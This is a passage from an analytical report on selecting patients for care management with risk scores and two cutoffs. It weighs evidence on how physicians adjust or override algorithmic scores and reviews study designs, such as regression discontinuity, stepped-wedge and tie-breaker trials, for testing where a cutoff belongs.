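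Physicians' referrals also displace people when a programme is full, so scarcity does not justify preferring them in every case. But when places are scarce, a health system has to defend its upper cutoff as a rule for turning people away, and it has to control the order of the offers. If it writes to 3,000 people about 1,300 places, the places go to whoever answers first, and people with unstable housing or no phone lose out. Calling patients in small batches, in order of priority, as places open up prevents this. Where there are almost no places, more offers achieve nothing. Miralles-Resurreccion and colleagues point out that the Philippines has ten cardiac rehabilitation programmes and needs more than 200,000 additional places a year, and they consider it unethical to introduce automatic referral where no capacity exists.

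## How well physicians correct the score

The formulas for the two cutoffs depend on how well physicians can tell which patients with similar scores would benefit, but the good and weak reviewers in the examples were invented. Several studies have examined real reviewers, either by comparing physicians' choices with a model's or by tracking what happened to the patients. Most measure later illness, cost or hospital use rather than whether patients benefited.

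### Who enrolled under the documented design

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether enrolment undid the bias that the cost label introduced into the score. They compared the 1.3% of patient-years that were enrolled with groups of the same size chosen by simple rules. For two of these groups, they kept the number of places at each percentile of the score and filled them either at random or with the patients who had the most predicted chronic conditions. For the other groups, they ignored the commercial score and chose the 1.3% with the highest predicted cost or the worst health.

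| Who gets the places | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Random choice at the same scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health at the same scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst health overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

If physicians added nothing to the score, enrolment would resemble a random choice among patients with the same scores. The Black share of enrolled patients was 0.9 percentage points higher than random choice would have produced, and it would have been 8.6 points higher if patients had been chosen by predicted health. Physicians therefore achieved about a tenth of that increase. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors "redress a small part of the algorithm's bias".

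Even that small part may be due to chance, since 0.9 points is only about 12 of the 1,300 enrolled patient-years. The paper gives a P value of 0.8348, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 83% of the time. This fits poorly with the standard errors in the same table, which are 0.3 points for each share and imply a P value of about 0.03. But those standard errors look too small, because the usual formula for a share of 1,300 observations gives about 1.1 points. With standard errors of that size, chance could easily produce the difference. The paper's table of patient characteristics also gives the programme's Black share as 18.2%, slightly below the share random choice would give, perhaps because it counts patients differently.

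The figures for illness are easier to interpret. Among people with the same scores, those who enrolled had no more chronic conditions than a random draw. Choosing people by predicted health would have nearly doubled the enrolled group's share of all chronic conditions, from 3.4% to 6.4%. The health model used the same kind of claims data as the cost score, so the health system could have found these sicker patients without physicians' help.

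Enrolled patients cost a third less than a random draw of patients with the same scores, so enrolment was not entirely random. Physicians may have passed over people whose spending a care manager could not change, such as those on expensive cancer treatment. The eligibility rules would also have lowered the average cost of enrolled patients by excluding nursing home residents, and some very ill patients may have refused to enrol. The programme itself could also have lowered costs, but a third would be a very large effect for care management.

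If physicians' choices explain the lower costs, the physicians were using information the score lacked. The health system had asked them who would benefit, not who had the most diagnoses. So the comparison fairly tests whether physicians offset the score's bias, but not whether they judged benefit well.

It also pools the two tiers. Physicians may have had no say over the automatic tier, although many of the enrolled patients probably came from the referral tier. If half of them did, and all of the correction happened there, physicians would have raised the Black share of their own referrals by 1.8 points, which is still small compared with 8.6 points.

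Choosing patients by predicted health at the same scores brings the Black share to 26.9%, most of the way to the 29.2% that ranking everyone by health would achieve. A health system that can't replace its cost score could therefore keep both cutoffs and also show physicians each patient's predicted health. The simulation always picks the sickest patients at each score across the whole hospital, but physicians see only their own patients and may ignore the prediction, so the real gain would be smaller.

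### Choosing from a short list

Physicians at Partners Healthcare had a more manageable task, since they reviewed only a short list of Medicare patients. The algorithm that produced the list relied partly on Impact Pro, the product in the 2019 study. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* analyses their decisions on 2,685 patients in 35 practices. The physicians judged 86.3% of the patients to be at high risk and referred 77.2% of those, or about two thirds of the list.

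Physicians used different information to judge risk and to choose whom to refer. They were more likely to call a patient high risk if the patient was older, had a higher risk score, or had spent more time in hospital or a nursing facility. When they chose whom to refer from the high-risk group, medical need mattered much less. They favoured older patients, people living in poorer areas and people who had not used hospice care. This suggests that physicians separate benefit from risk. Favouring poorer areas could also offset part of the error in a cost label, if people there get less care than they need.

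However, whether a patient was judged high risk or referred depended heavily on the practice. After adjustment for differences between patients, the share judged high risk ranged from 36% to 99% across practices, and the share referred from 18% to 96%. Some of this variation may be justified, because a practice with its own addiction counsellor needs a care manager less. But community health centres, which mainly serve people on low incomes, referred a smaller share of their high-risk patients than other practices did. Individual physicians can therefore favour poorer patients even while the clinics that many of those patients use make fewer referrals.

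The true spread is wider, because the analysis left out practices that did not distinguish between their patients, for example by marking all or none of them as high risk. The methods section gives 44 such practices with 788 patients, while the discussion of limitations gives 43 with 763. Either way, they outnumber the 35 practices in the analysis. Their lists were short, averaging about 18 names, so some physicians may have considered each patient and agreed with every name. Even so, referring everyone or no one on a list adds no information beyond the score.

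*Clinician Considerations When Selecting High-Risk Patients for Care Management* (2015) reports 20 interviews at the same organisation, each with a physician and the care manager who worked with them. All 20 pairs considered the patient's illnesses and home life. The table lists some other considerations they mentioned.

| Consideration | Share of interviews |
|---|---|
| No family or social support | 90% |
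| Trouble understanding instructions or finding a way through the health system | 85% |
| Unstable home, such as addiction, hoarding or a spouse's recent death | 75% |
| Anxiety about health, with frequent calls or urgent visits | 65% |
| Frailty, advanced age or risk of falling | 60% |
| Poor insight into their own illness | 55% |
| Money problems, such as unemployment or unstable housing | 35% |

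Claims data contain almost none of this information apart from age. The interviews also show why motivation is hard to use as a criterion. Nearly half of the pairs thought that patients who could speak up for themselves might not need a care manager. They said they would include patients who denied how ill they were, although they expected these patients to be hard to engage. A model trained on past participation would probably rank these patients low.

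Physicians also removed patients whose needs were already met elsewhere, for example by a transplant clinic or a group home. These decisions depended as much on knowing the programme as on knowing the patient. Some physicians excluded patients whose main problem was psychiatric illness or substance use because they believed the programme lacked the resources to help. Two identical patients will get different decisions if their physicians disagree about what the programme can do.

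The interviews show what physicians believe they consider, which may differ from what they do. The organisation's leaders also picked the participants, who may have been unusually committed to the programme. Still, the referral data support part of their account, since physicians did favour older patients and those from poorer areas.

### Physicians and a model choosing separately

At Partners, the physicians saw only patients whom the algorithm had already selected. In a German project, physicians and a model independently selected patients from the same population. *Identification of Patients Likely to Benefit From Care Management Programs* (2011) describes the selection, and Freund, Gondan and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of physician referral and insurance claims data-based risk prediction as approaches*, report what happened to them over the following year.

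The project covered 6,026 patients at ten primary care practices, all insured with one sickness fund. The model flagged patients above the 90th percentile for risk of a hospital stay. Fourteen physicians reviewed lists of their patients and chose up to 30 for a planned programme, without seeing the model's results. Both selections were limited to people with diabetes, asthma, chronic lung disease, heart failure or late-life depression, and excluded anyone with dementia or active cancer or on dialysis. The programme did not start until the end of 2010, so it could hardly have affected that year's outcomes.

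| Chosen by | Patients followed | Predicted annual cost | In hospital in 2010 | Died in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician only | 203 | €4,541 | 26% | 2% |
| Model only | 281 | €8,760 | 49% | 10% |
| Both | 30 | €8,279 | 43% | 0% |
| Neither | 5,351 | €2,882 | 19% | 2% |

The model was much better than physicians at finding people who would go into hospital. Physicians and the model also agreed on only 30 patients. This overlap is small, because two unrelated selections of these sizes would share about 13 people by chance, and more when both had to choose from the same few diagnoses. The Michigan practices that chose patients for a health plan's programme had agreed just as little with the plan's criteria.

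To judge a referral tier, it is useful to compare patients whom the model rates alike. Among the patients it flagged, the 30 whom physicians also chose were no more likely to go into hospital than the rest (43% against 49%), but none of them died within the year, while 10% of the rest did. At that death rate, all 30 would survive only about 4% of the time. Physicians seem to have avoided patients close to death, as they did at Partners when they passed over people who had used hospice care. An automatic tier does not screen out such patients unless the health system's eligibility rules do, and even excluding patients with cancer or on dialysis did not remove them from the German model's list.

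Among patients the model had not flagged, those chosen by physicians went into hospital more often than those not chosen (26% against 19%). Much of this difference may come from the selection rules rather than from extra information the physicians had. They had to choose people with chronic illnesses, and the patients they chose had a median age of 70, compared with 56 for those not chosen. Picking older people with diabetes or heart failure at random might have done as well.

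Freund and colleagues make a stronger claim for physicians. Between 2007 and 2010, hospital admissions rose by 34% a year among patients chosen only by physicians and fell by 15% a year among those chosen only by the model. They suggest that physicians may foresee decline in patients who are still fairly well. Admissions fell in the model's group largely because patients picked for a period of poor health tend to improve afterwards, and the model used data from 2007 and 2008.

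The yearly figures are weaker evidence of foresight. Among the patients physicians chose, 16% had at least one hospital stay in 2007, 22% in 2008, 27% in 2009 and 26% in 2010. Physicians made their choices in autumn 2009, so most of the rise had already happened. They may have noticed patients who had recently got worse, whom the model missed because its data stopped at the end of 2008. That would still be useful, but a health system could get part of the same benefit by updating the scores more often.

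Physicians also chose people who were more willing to join programmes. About 81% of the patients they chose had already joined one of Germany's voluntary disease programmes, compared with 56% of those selected by the model. A care manager may achieve more with willing patients. But a physician who selects for willingness will tend to favour people already well connected to the health system, and care management may add less to the care they already get.

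### Adjusting a score

Clinicians can also contribute their knowledge by changing the score. According to Weissman, Crane-Droesch and colleagues (2022), one track of Comprehensive Primary Care Plus, a US payment programme, required practices to score patients with an algorithm and then have clinicians adjust the result using their intuition and knowledge of the patient. *Perceptions of Risk Stratification Workflows in Primary Care* calls this adjudication, to distinguish it from assigning a score by clinical intuition alone.

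In the second half of 2018, clinicians at Oregon Health & Science University reviewed the risk scores of 47,940 patients. A model built into the electronic record had sorted the patients into five categories by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Clinicians could move a patient up or down one category. They left 85.7% of the scores unchanged, lowered 7.5% and raised 6.8%.

Clinicians' changes to the scores slightly improved prediction of outcomes over the following year. The AUC (0.5 is guessing) rose from 0.649 to 0.663 for hospital admission and from 0.721 to 0.753 for death. Among patients whose scores clinicians raised, 32% visited an emergency department, were admitted to hospital or died, compared with 26% of those whose scores they lowered. The two groups started with different scores, so this gap is weak evidence of how good the individual changes were.

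Later hospital use is also an incomplete test of clinicians' changes to the scores, because some clinicians admitted to raising scores to get a patient extra help, regardless of the patient's risk. The adjusted scores determined who was considered for care management, so if the programme kept some of those patients out of hospital, accurate changes would look like mistakes.

Clinicians were more likely to raise the scores of Black patients than of other patients with similar measured severity. These adjustments would help if the model underrated Black patients' needs, but they could also reflect stereotypes about who is at risk. Among Black patients, the adjusted scores did not predict outcomes significantly better than the original ones. Only about 1,400 patients (3%) were Black, too few to tell whether clinicians were correcting a bias or adding one.

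In *Primary care practices' ability to predict future risk of expenditures and hospitalization*, Dorr, Ross and colleagues (2021) compared six Oregon practices' own risk ratings with a standard Medicare score. The practices rated 40,342 patients, but only 3,381 had reliable outcome data. Both methods flagged about the same number of patients as high-risk. The practices flagged 26% of the patients who later went into hospital, and the Medicare score flagged 36%. For patients who cost $30,000 or more, the shares were 26% and 40%. The two methods were about equally good at identifying frequent emergency department users.

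Dorr and colleagues also conclude that adjudication improves prediction. The four practices that adjudicated an algorithm's score identified 36% of the patients who were later hospitalized, while the practice that used intuition alone identified 13%. But the Medicare score identified 44% in the same four adjudicating practices. Only one practice relied on intuition and one on an algorithm without adjudication, so any difference between the methods could be a difference between practices. To isolate the effect of adjudication, the researchers would have needed each practice's scores from before clinicians changed them.

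Practices that thought highly of their own method trailed the Medicare score by more than practices that doubted theirs. The confident practices identified 18 percentage points fewer of the expensive patients than the score did, and the doubtful practices 9 points fewer. A health system therefore shouldn't judge its referral tier by asking physicians whether it works.

Oak Street Health, a US primary care company for people on Medicare, made a similar comparison to decide how often patients should have appointments. Bhatt, Majerczyk and colleagues (2022) found in *Primary Care Visit Cadence Based on Risk* that machine learning predicted future costs and hospital stays better than clinicians' judgement did, but not deaths. The company switched to the model and let care teams move patients up or down a tier. The teams usually agreed with the model, which could mean either that the model was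 right or that the teams deferred to it.

These comparisons favour the model for ranking patients by future hospital use or cost, but they don't show whether physicians are better at judging who would benefit from the programme. Physicians seem to recognise when patients are near death, already well cared for or struggling at home, and these circumstances affect what a care manager can do. A study of benefit would have to offer the programme at random among patients physicians had chosen and among those they had not, then compare its effect in the two groups.

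### When the score on the screen is wrong

None of these studies shows what reviewers do when a score is clearly wrong. The best evidence comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave hotline staff some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did.

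Staff at the hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a model gave most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. If the score for the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation. These calls resemble an automatic tier with a right of refusal, while calls with lower scores resemble a referral tier in which staff must decide every case.

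The fault caused some database queries to return zeros, so the model could miss a family's earlier contact with child welfare services. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. The analysis covers 11,802 calls from before and after the launch and leaves out those the county was legally required to investigate.

Staff paid attention to the score. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, probably because it had no capacity for more, but among calls whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

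Staff did reject the label more often when it was wrong, though. They investigated 66% of all calls shown as mandatory, compared with 57% of those wrongly shown that way. Some of the investigations of wrongly labelled calls may have been justified, since a call can fall just short of the mandatory level and still be worrying.

Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Calls that belonged in the mandatory group were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. The investigations suggest that staff were right, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited in the 11 to 15 range, compared with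 15% of the others.

The pattern may reflect which mistake staff feared more. Ignoring a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges that found the opposite pattern. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. A physician reviewing a care management list has less reason than a hotline worker to look for underrated patients, because a referral takes work and patients who miss out on a care manager rarely complain.

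The kind of error matters even more. Hotline staff had heard the call and could look up the correct records in the county's data system. A physician is in much the same position when a faulty diagnosis code distorts a score. With label-choice bias, there may be no wrong entry to find. The physician would have to notice that this patient is sicker than others with the same score, which requires knowing how sick those others are. The Allegheny results are therefore good evidence that review can catch faulty data, but they don't contradict the weak correction in the 2019 study.

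### Deference, distrust and the conditions for useful review

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's recommendation even when available information shows it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when a physician passes over a struggling patient because the score is low. A commission error is acting on a mistaken recommendation and overlooking the evidence against it, as when a physician refers a dying patient because the score is high.

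The two-cutoff design makes omission errors more likely below the lower cutoff, where physicians receive no prompt. A physician may reasonably assume that the system has already checked everyone. If the health system accepts referrals of unlisted patients, it should say so on the list and explain that patients who are not listed may still need care management.

Reviewers can also err by trusting a model too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Giving people some control over the result reduces this aversion. Letting physicians adjust a score may therefore keep them engaged, but uneven adjustments could treat some groups of patients unfairly. In Kentucky's courts, according to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black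 defendants than for White ones. The racial gap in detention grew after the courts introduced the scores.

Review works best when the reviewer has independent information. In Allegheny, hotline staff had the call and the original records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people trained with the score would do as well. In care management, the most valuable information missing from claims is about the patient's home life. A summary of the claims gives the physician little that the model has not already used, so the health system should make it easy for the physician to open the full record or call the patient.

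Reviewers also need time. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that link time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on automated advice. The Partners physicians in the interview study each had between 1 and 39 patients to review, compared with the 840 calculated earlier for the documented design. The evidence that physicians weigh social support and insight into illness comes from these short lists, so it would be risky to assume that they would do the same with a list of 840.

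Third, physicians need a stated criterion. The German physicians received no selection criteria beyond the eligible diagnoses and a description of the programme. Partners gave its practices guidance but left them wide discretion, and their referral rates varied enormously. None of these studies compared a clear criterion with a vague one, so the effect of a clear criterion on accuracy is unknown. But asking whether a patient "would benefit" leaves each physician to guess what the programme can do. A health system could instead ask whether the patient has a problem that a care manager can change within a year, and list examples such as missed medicines, lack of transport or conflicting instructions from specialists. It should also say whether the programme accepts people with psychiatric illness or addiction.

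Health systems also have to decide when to show physicians the score. A physician who sees it first can demand stronger evidence before referring a patient near the lower cutoff, which the earlier calculations suggest is worthwhile, but may also just defer to the score. Physicians could instead answer the question about benefit before seeing the score. The health system could then combine the two, enrolling patients with high scores unless the physician sees no benefit, and patients with low scores only if the physician gives a specific reason. This would keep the physician's answer independent of the score and show how often physicians would have disagreed with the model.

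## Testing whether a cutoff is in the right place

The cutoff calculations relied on estimates of benefit, cost and review accuracy, any of which may be wrong. A health system can test a cutoff by finding out what happens to the patients closest to it. The cutoff is in the right place if patients just above it gain more from the action it triggers than the action costs, and those just below it would gain less than that cost.

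Without automatic enrolment, patients at the upper cutoff would still be reviewed by a physician, who might refer them anyway. Evidence that the programme works therefore doesn't justify the upper cutoff by itself. An accurate risk score doesn't justify it either, because a patient's risk is not the same as how much the programme would help them. No published study appears to compare patients on either side of the 97th or the 55th percentile, so the best evidence comes from programmes with other cutoffs.

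### Why costs fall without a programme

The easiest test is to compare patients' costs before and after they enrol. If the health system picked patients for their high past costs, this comparison almost always shows a saving because of regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme year tend to be closer to their own average the next year. In this invented population of 10,000, nobody receives any extra help.

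| Patients | Number | Chance of a $50,000 year | Cost in other years | Had a $50,000 year last year | Their average cost this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronically ill | 1,000 | 50% | $10,000 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Usually healthy | 9,000 | 5% | $2,000 | 450 | $4,400 |

If a programme enrolled all 950 patients who had a $50,000 year, their average cost would fall to about $17,900, even if its care managers never contacted them. The programme would appear to save $32,100 per patient, but total spending in the population would stay the same because other patients would have expensive years.

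A trial in Camden, New Jersey, found this error in a well-known programme. The Camden Coalition sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to visit people who were often in hospital. In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomized 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care. All had at least two chronic conditions and at least one other admission in the previous six months. The programme gave patients a lot of help, averaging 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls each.

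In the six months after discharge, 62.3% of patients in the programme returned to hospital. The entry rules required a hospital stay in the six months before enrolment, so a before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 38 percentage points from 100%. But 61.7% of the control group also returned, which is a fall of 38 points without the programme. The adjusted difference between the groups was 0.8 points in the control group's favour, with a confidence interval from 6.0 points fewer readmissions in the programme group to 7.6 points more. The trial therefore rules out a benefit close to 38 points, but a modest benefit remains possible.

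Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed the trial data and found that greater participation was associated with fewer readmissions at 30 and 90 days. Some of the researchers worked for the coalition. The trial's average effect was zero, so if patients who were likely to take part did benefit, either the others in the programme group did worse than similar controls or the pattern is partly chance. The reanalysis is a reason to run another trial with better engagement, but it doesn't overturn the first trial's result.

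A prospective risk score partly avoids regression to the mean, because a well-calibrated prediction already includes the expected fall. An analyst can then compare patients' actual outcomes with their predicted ones, provided the model is accurate at the top of the ranking. If the model overestimates the highest risks, the comparison will overstate the programme's benefit.

An apparent saving may also come from other new services that patients receive during the same period, a problem Kripalani calls co-intervention in a commentary in *Implementation Science Workshop*. The Dutch *Hotspotters Project* tries to deal with regression to the mean by following its patients for two to eight months before the programme starts, so that the researchers can observe the fall that happens without it.

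### Comparing enrolled with unenrolled patients

Using unenrolled patients as a comparison group removes the fall that both groups share, but the groups may differ in other ways. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system that also insures its patients, runs a programme that follows people by telephone for 30 days after they leave hospital, checking their medicines and arranging appointments. Before 2022, patients with a predicted risk below 25% entered the programme only if a case manager referred them. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* reports that 12.5% of those referred returned to hospital or died within 30 days, compared with 9.9% of those not referred, which would suggest that the programme did harm if the two groups were otherwise alike.

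Kaiser then randomized 9,959 low-risk patients selected by a model of expected benefit. According to *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*, 7.7% of those assigned to the programme returned to hospital, compared with 8.2% of those assigned to usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the programme no longer appeared harmful. It had probably appeared harmful before because case managers were picking patients who were more likely to return to hospital.

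In the same study, the researchers also count a fall in readmissions as support for the programme, but most of that fall must have had another cause. The ratio of actual to expected readmissions fell from 0.97 before the trial to 0.79 during it. Only half of the patients in the trial were assigned to the programme, and their readmission rate was only 6% lower than that of the other half, which would bring the ratio down to about 0.94. When Kaiser later offered the programme to every eligible patient, the ratio was 0.81, no lower than during the trial.

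### Patients just either side of a cutoff

A regression discontinuity study uses the cutoff itself to form comparable groups. A patient just above it and one just below have almost the same score, so a sudden difference in their outcomes probably comes from the action that the cutoff triggers. The analyst fits one line to the outcomes below the cutoff and another to those above it, then measures the gap where they meet:

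outcome = a + b(score − cutoff) + τA + dA(score − cutoff)

A is 1 for patients above the cutoff and 0 for those below. The slope is b below the cutoff and b + d above it, and τ (tau) is the jump at the cutoff. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* applies this method to a US policy that penalizes hospitals for readmissions within 30 days. The method suits this policy because patients who return on day 30 are unlikely to differ much from those who return on day 31.

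The method fails if staff can raise a chosen patient's score above the cutoff, or if patients become eligible for another service at the same score. In care management, patients also cross the cutoff when the health system updates its scores. The analyst should use each patient's score from a fixed date. Otherwise, patients who worsened after that date will end up in the enrolled group.

*Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* (Marafino, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to the Kaiser programme, which also has two cutoffs. From 2016, patients whose predicted risk of readmission or death within 30 days was at least 25% automatically received follow-up calls. Those at 45% or above were supposed to receive more calls. Neither cutoff triggered a physician's review, although clinicians could add patients with lower scores. Managers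 chose both cutoffs to fit the available staff.

| Patients | What the study compared | Change in readmissions, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Near 25% risk | Just above the cutoff with just below | −2.7 (−3.2 to −2.2) |
| Near 45% risk | Just above the cutoff with just below | −1.2 (−2.6 to 0.1) |
| All above 25% | Change over time, relative to lower-risk patients | −2.5 (−3.1 to −2.0) |

The result at the 25% cutoff is strong evidence that the programme helped patients near that level of risk. It includes everyone assigned to the programme, but only 36% of them enrolled during the period with records. If enrolment caused the whole effect, the reduction per enrolled patient would be about 7.7 points (the overall reduction of 2.7 points divided by 0.35, the jump in enrolment at the cutoff). Marafino and colleagues estimate 3.8 points after allowing for non-enrolment. The figures may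 differ because the enrolment records covered only part of the period. A reduction of 7.7 points would be very large for a series of phone calls, so the lower figure is easier to believe, unless being flagged also changed patients' care before they left hospital.

The result at 45% can't show whether more calls would have helped patients, because the cutoff hardly changed what they received. The comparison is meant to be between more intensive and standard follow-up, but enrolled patients above 45% averaged 5.8 contacts and those between the cutoffs averaged 5.6.

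### What a jump says about moving the cutoff

A large benefit at the cutoff usually suggests that the cutoff is too high, because patients just below it are nearly identical and would probably gain nearly as much. Suppose a readmission costs $20,000 and the programme costs $300 for each patient assigned to it (both figures are invented). At 25% risk, preventing 2.7 readmissions per 100 patients saves $540 per patient, so the health system should lower the cutoff until the saving per patient at the cutoff falls to $300.

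The regression discontinuity result can't show how far down that is, because it estimates the effect only at the cutoff. The benefit could shrink quickly below 25% or stay the same. Extending the fitted lines further would require knowing how patients at 15% respond to a programme that almost none of them received.

Kaiser's later trial gives some evidence on whether the programme would pay for itself at a predicted risk of about 13%, the median among its patients. The 0.5-point reduction is worth $100 per patient, below the assumed cost of $300. The confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from a reduction of 1.6 points to an increase of 0.6, so the saving could be as high as $320 and the question isn't quite settled. The trial also included only low-risk patients with high expected benefit, so the average patient at 13% might gain less.

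Patients far above the cutoff may benefit less than those closer to it. For Kaiser's patients above 45%, a separate comparison over time found no clear reduction in readmissions. *Predicting preventable hospital readmissions with causal machine learning* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) predicted the largest effects for patients at somewhat lower risk. *Effectiveness of multidisciplinary team case management* found that patients with higher risk scores benefited no more than others from case management, and had slightly more emergency admissions, about 0.02 per patient per month. If benefit peaks in the middle of the ranking, no single cutoff on risk is right, because the group above it includes the patients who gain least. Automatic enrolment at the top would then be hard to justify wherever the cutoff was set.

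### Moving the cutoff at random

A health system can learn about a wider range of scores by randomly assigning some clinics a high cutoff and others a low one. Researchers then compare patients whose scores fall between the two cutoffs. These patients qualify at some clinics and not at others, for reasons unrelated to their health.

The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care for former members of the US military, tested a cutoff on a score for patients on opioid painkillers. The score predicts their risk of an overdose or suicide-related event within a year. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes how the agency issued a notice in March 2018 requiring its medical centres to review the care of patients in the top 1%. It then randomized the centres to extend the reviews to the top 5% either 9 or 15 months after the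 notice. This is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site eventually makes the change, at a randomly assigned time.

The trial resembles a test of the lower cutoff in a two-cutoff programme because its cutoff triggered a review by a team of clinicians. The main differences are that the reviews were mandatory and were meant to make treatment safer rather than to give patients a place with a care manager. The cutoff moved from a predicted risk of 16.6% to 6.1%. The comparison covered 44,042 patients between those levels at 140 centres, with about four months of follow-up for each patient.

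The lower cutoff increased the share of patients with a recorded review from 4.2% to 29.8%, so more than two thirds of those who now qualified still had none. The extra work strained staff at many centres. The share of patients with a serious event, such as an overdose, fall or suicide attempt, was 12.2% in both groups. This measure may miss some benefit, because such events had more chances to be recorded for patients who had more contact with the centres.

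The result for deaths was more encouraging, with 22% lower odds under the lower cutoff (confidence interval 6% to 35%). However, the researchers added this outcome after the trial had begun. The raw death rates were almost equal, 6.7% under the high cutoff and 6.9% under the low one, and the benefit appeared only after adjustment for time, medical centre and patients' characteristics. A stepped-wedge trial needs to adjust for time because the change always comes later, but the adjustment makes the result depend on the statistical model.

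The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Lowering the odds of death by 22% would reduce a death rate of 6.7% to about 5.3%, or 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Only 26 more patients per 100 had a review. To account for the whole reduction, reviews would have had to prevent about four fifths of the deaths expected among those 26, unless the teams chose patients at far higher risk than the rest. The "very high" risk label may have changed patients' care even without a recorded review, but chance probably contributed too.

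The average effect may also hide harm to some patients. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023) summarises a second analysis, of patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. Mandatory review increased their odds of death. A health system that moves a cutoff should therefore decide before the trial which groups to examine separately. The trial also can't show whether reviewing the top 1% was worthwhile, because those patients qualified throughout.

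A much larger trial varied the cutoff for a programme closer to care management. Two US health plans and Health Dialog, a health coaching company, randomized 174,120 people to a usual or an enhanced strategy, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Telephone care management strategy reduces healthcare costs and hospitalizations*. Both groups received the same telephone coaching, but the enhanced strategy used lower cutoffs for predicted cost, so more people qualified. NCPA's *Patient Power Matters*, a think-tank blog post, reports 10% fewer hospital admissions and savings of $7.96 per member per month, for a programme that cost less than $2.

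If those figures are right, the original cutoff was too high. The savings are averaged over all members, including the many who never received a call. If the new rules brought in 10 more of every 100 members (an invented figure), each would have saved about $80 a month. But Global Family Doctor's *Telephone care to promote self-management and decrease costs* notes that the enhanced strategy also added qualifying health conditions. The trial tested both changes together, so some of the savings may have come from patients with the newly added conditions who would have met the old cost cutoff.

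Cutoffs also change without an experiment. *On the impact of predictive analytics driven disease management interventions* describes a programme that sent nurses a list of the members most likely to go into hospital. The length of the list depended on how many people the nurses could contact, so a member with a given score might get a call only when staffing was good. A health system that has kept its old lists can use this variation as evidence with little extra work, provided that staffing didn't change for reasons that also affected patients, such as a bad winter.

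### Randomizing access to the score

Giving clinicians a score without telling them what to do with it may achieve little. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of software called PRISM in 32 general practices in Wales with 230,099 patients. PRISM showed each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the following year and sorted patients into four groups, with the 0.5% at highest risk in the top group. Clusters of practices received the software in random order. The training suggested home visits and team meetings for patients at higher risk, but no score required a particular action.

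Emergency admissions rose by 1% after practices received the software, and the cost of care rose by £76 per patient per year. The software itself cost only 11 pence per patient in the first year. Snooks and colleagues suggest that it alerted doctors to unmet needs and made them more willing to send people to hospital. When practices received the software, they also had to start identifying high-risk patients in return for a government payment, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

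Neither is likely to have caused the whole increase. Staff at each practice logged in eight times on average, mostly to print lists for the payment scheme. Yet costs rose by £61 per patient even in the lowest-risk group, which made up 80% of patients and whose members practices had little reason to look up. That rise is more likely to have come from other changes over time that the adjustment did not fully remove.

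The reported finding that admissions rose most among high-risk patients also depends on using a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to patients with many admissions. Average admissions per patient in the two highest-risk groups were slightly lower with the software. The trial is good evidence that handing out scores did not reduce hospital use, but weak evidence that it caused harm. It can't show where to put a cutoff, because no cutoff triggered a definite action. Sheth and colleagues' comparison of risk and benefit rankings in Washington included only patients in the top 30% for risk, so it couldn't test whether 30% was the right limit.

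### A randomized band around the upper cutoff

The upper cutoff decides whether a patient is enrolled automatically or reviewed by a physician, and none of these studies compares the two. A health system could compare them with a tie-breaker design, in which people at the top of a ranking receive the treatment, people at the bottom do not, and chance decides for those in the middle (*Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, 2018). *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) traces the design to Campbell, who proposed in 1969 to break ties by lot among people with equal scores. Universities have since used the design to offer remedial English to new students.

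Randomizing even part of the ranking gives more precise estimates than a regression discontinuity. As *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) explains, treatment and score are so closely linked under a strict cutoff that their effects are hard to separate. The size of the penalty follows from a simple model in which outcomes lie on one straight line with treatment and another without it. If ranks are evenly spread, the cutoff is in the middle and Δ is the share of people randomized, the number of patients needed, relative to a trial that randomizes everyone, is

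1 / (1 − ¾(1 − Δ²)²)

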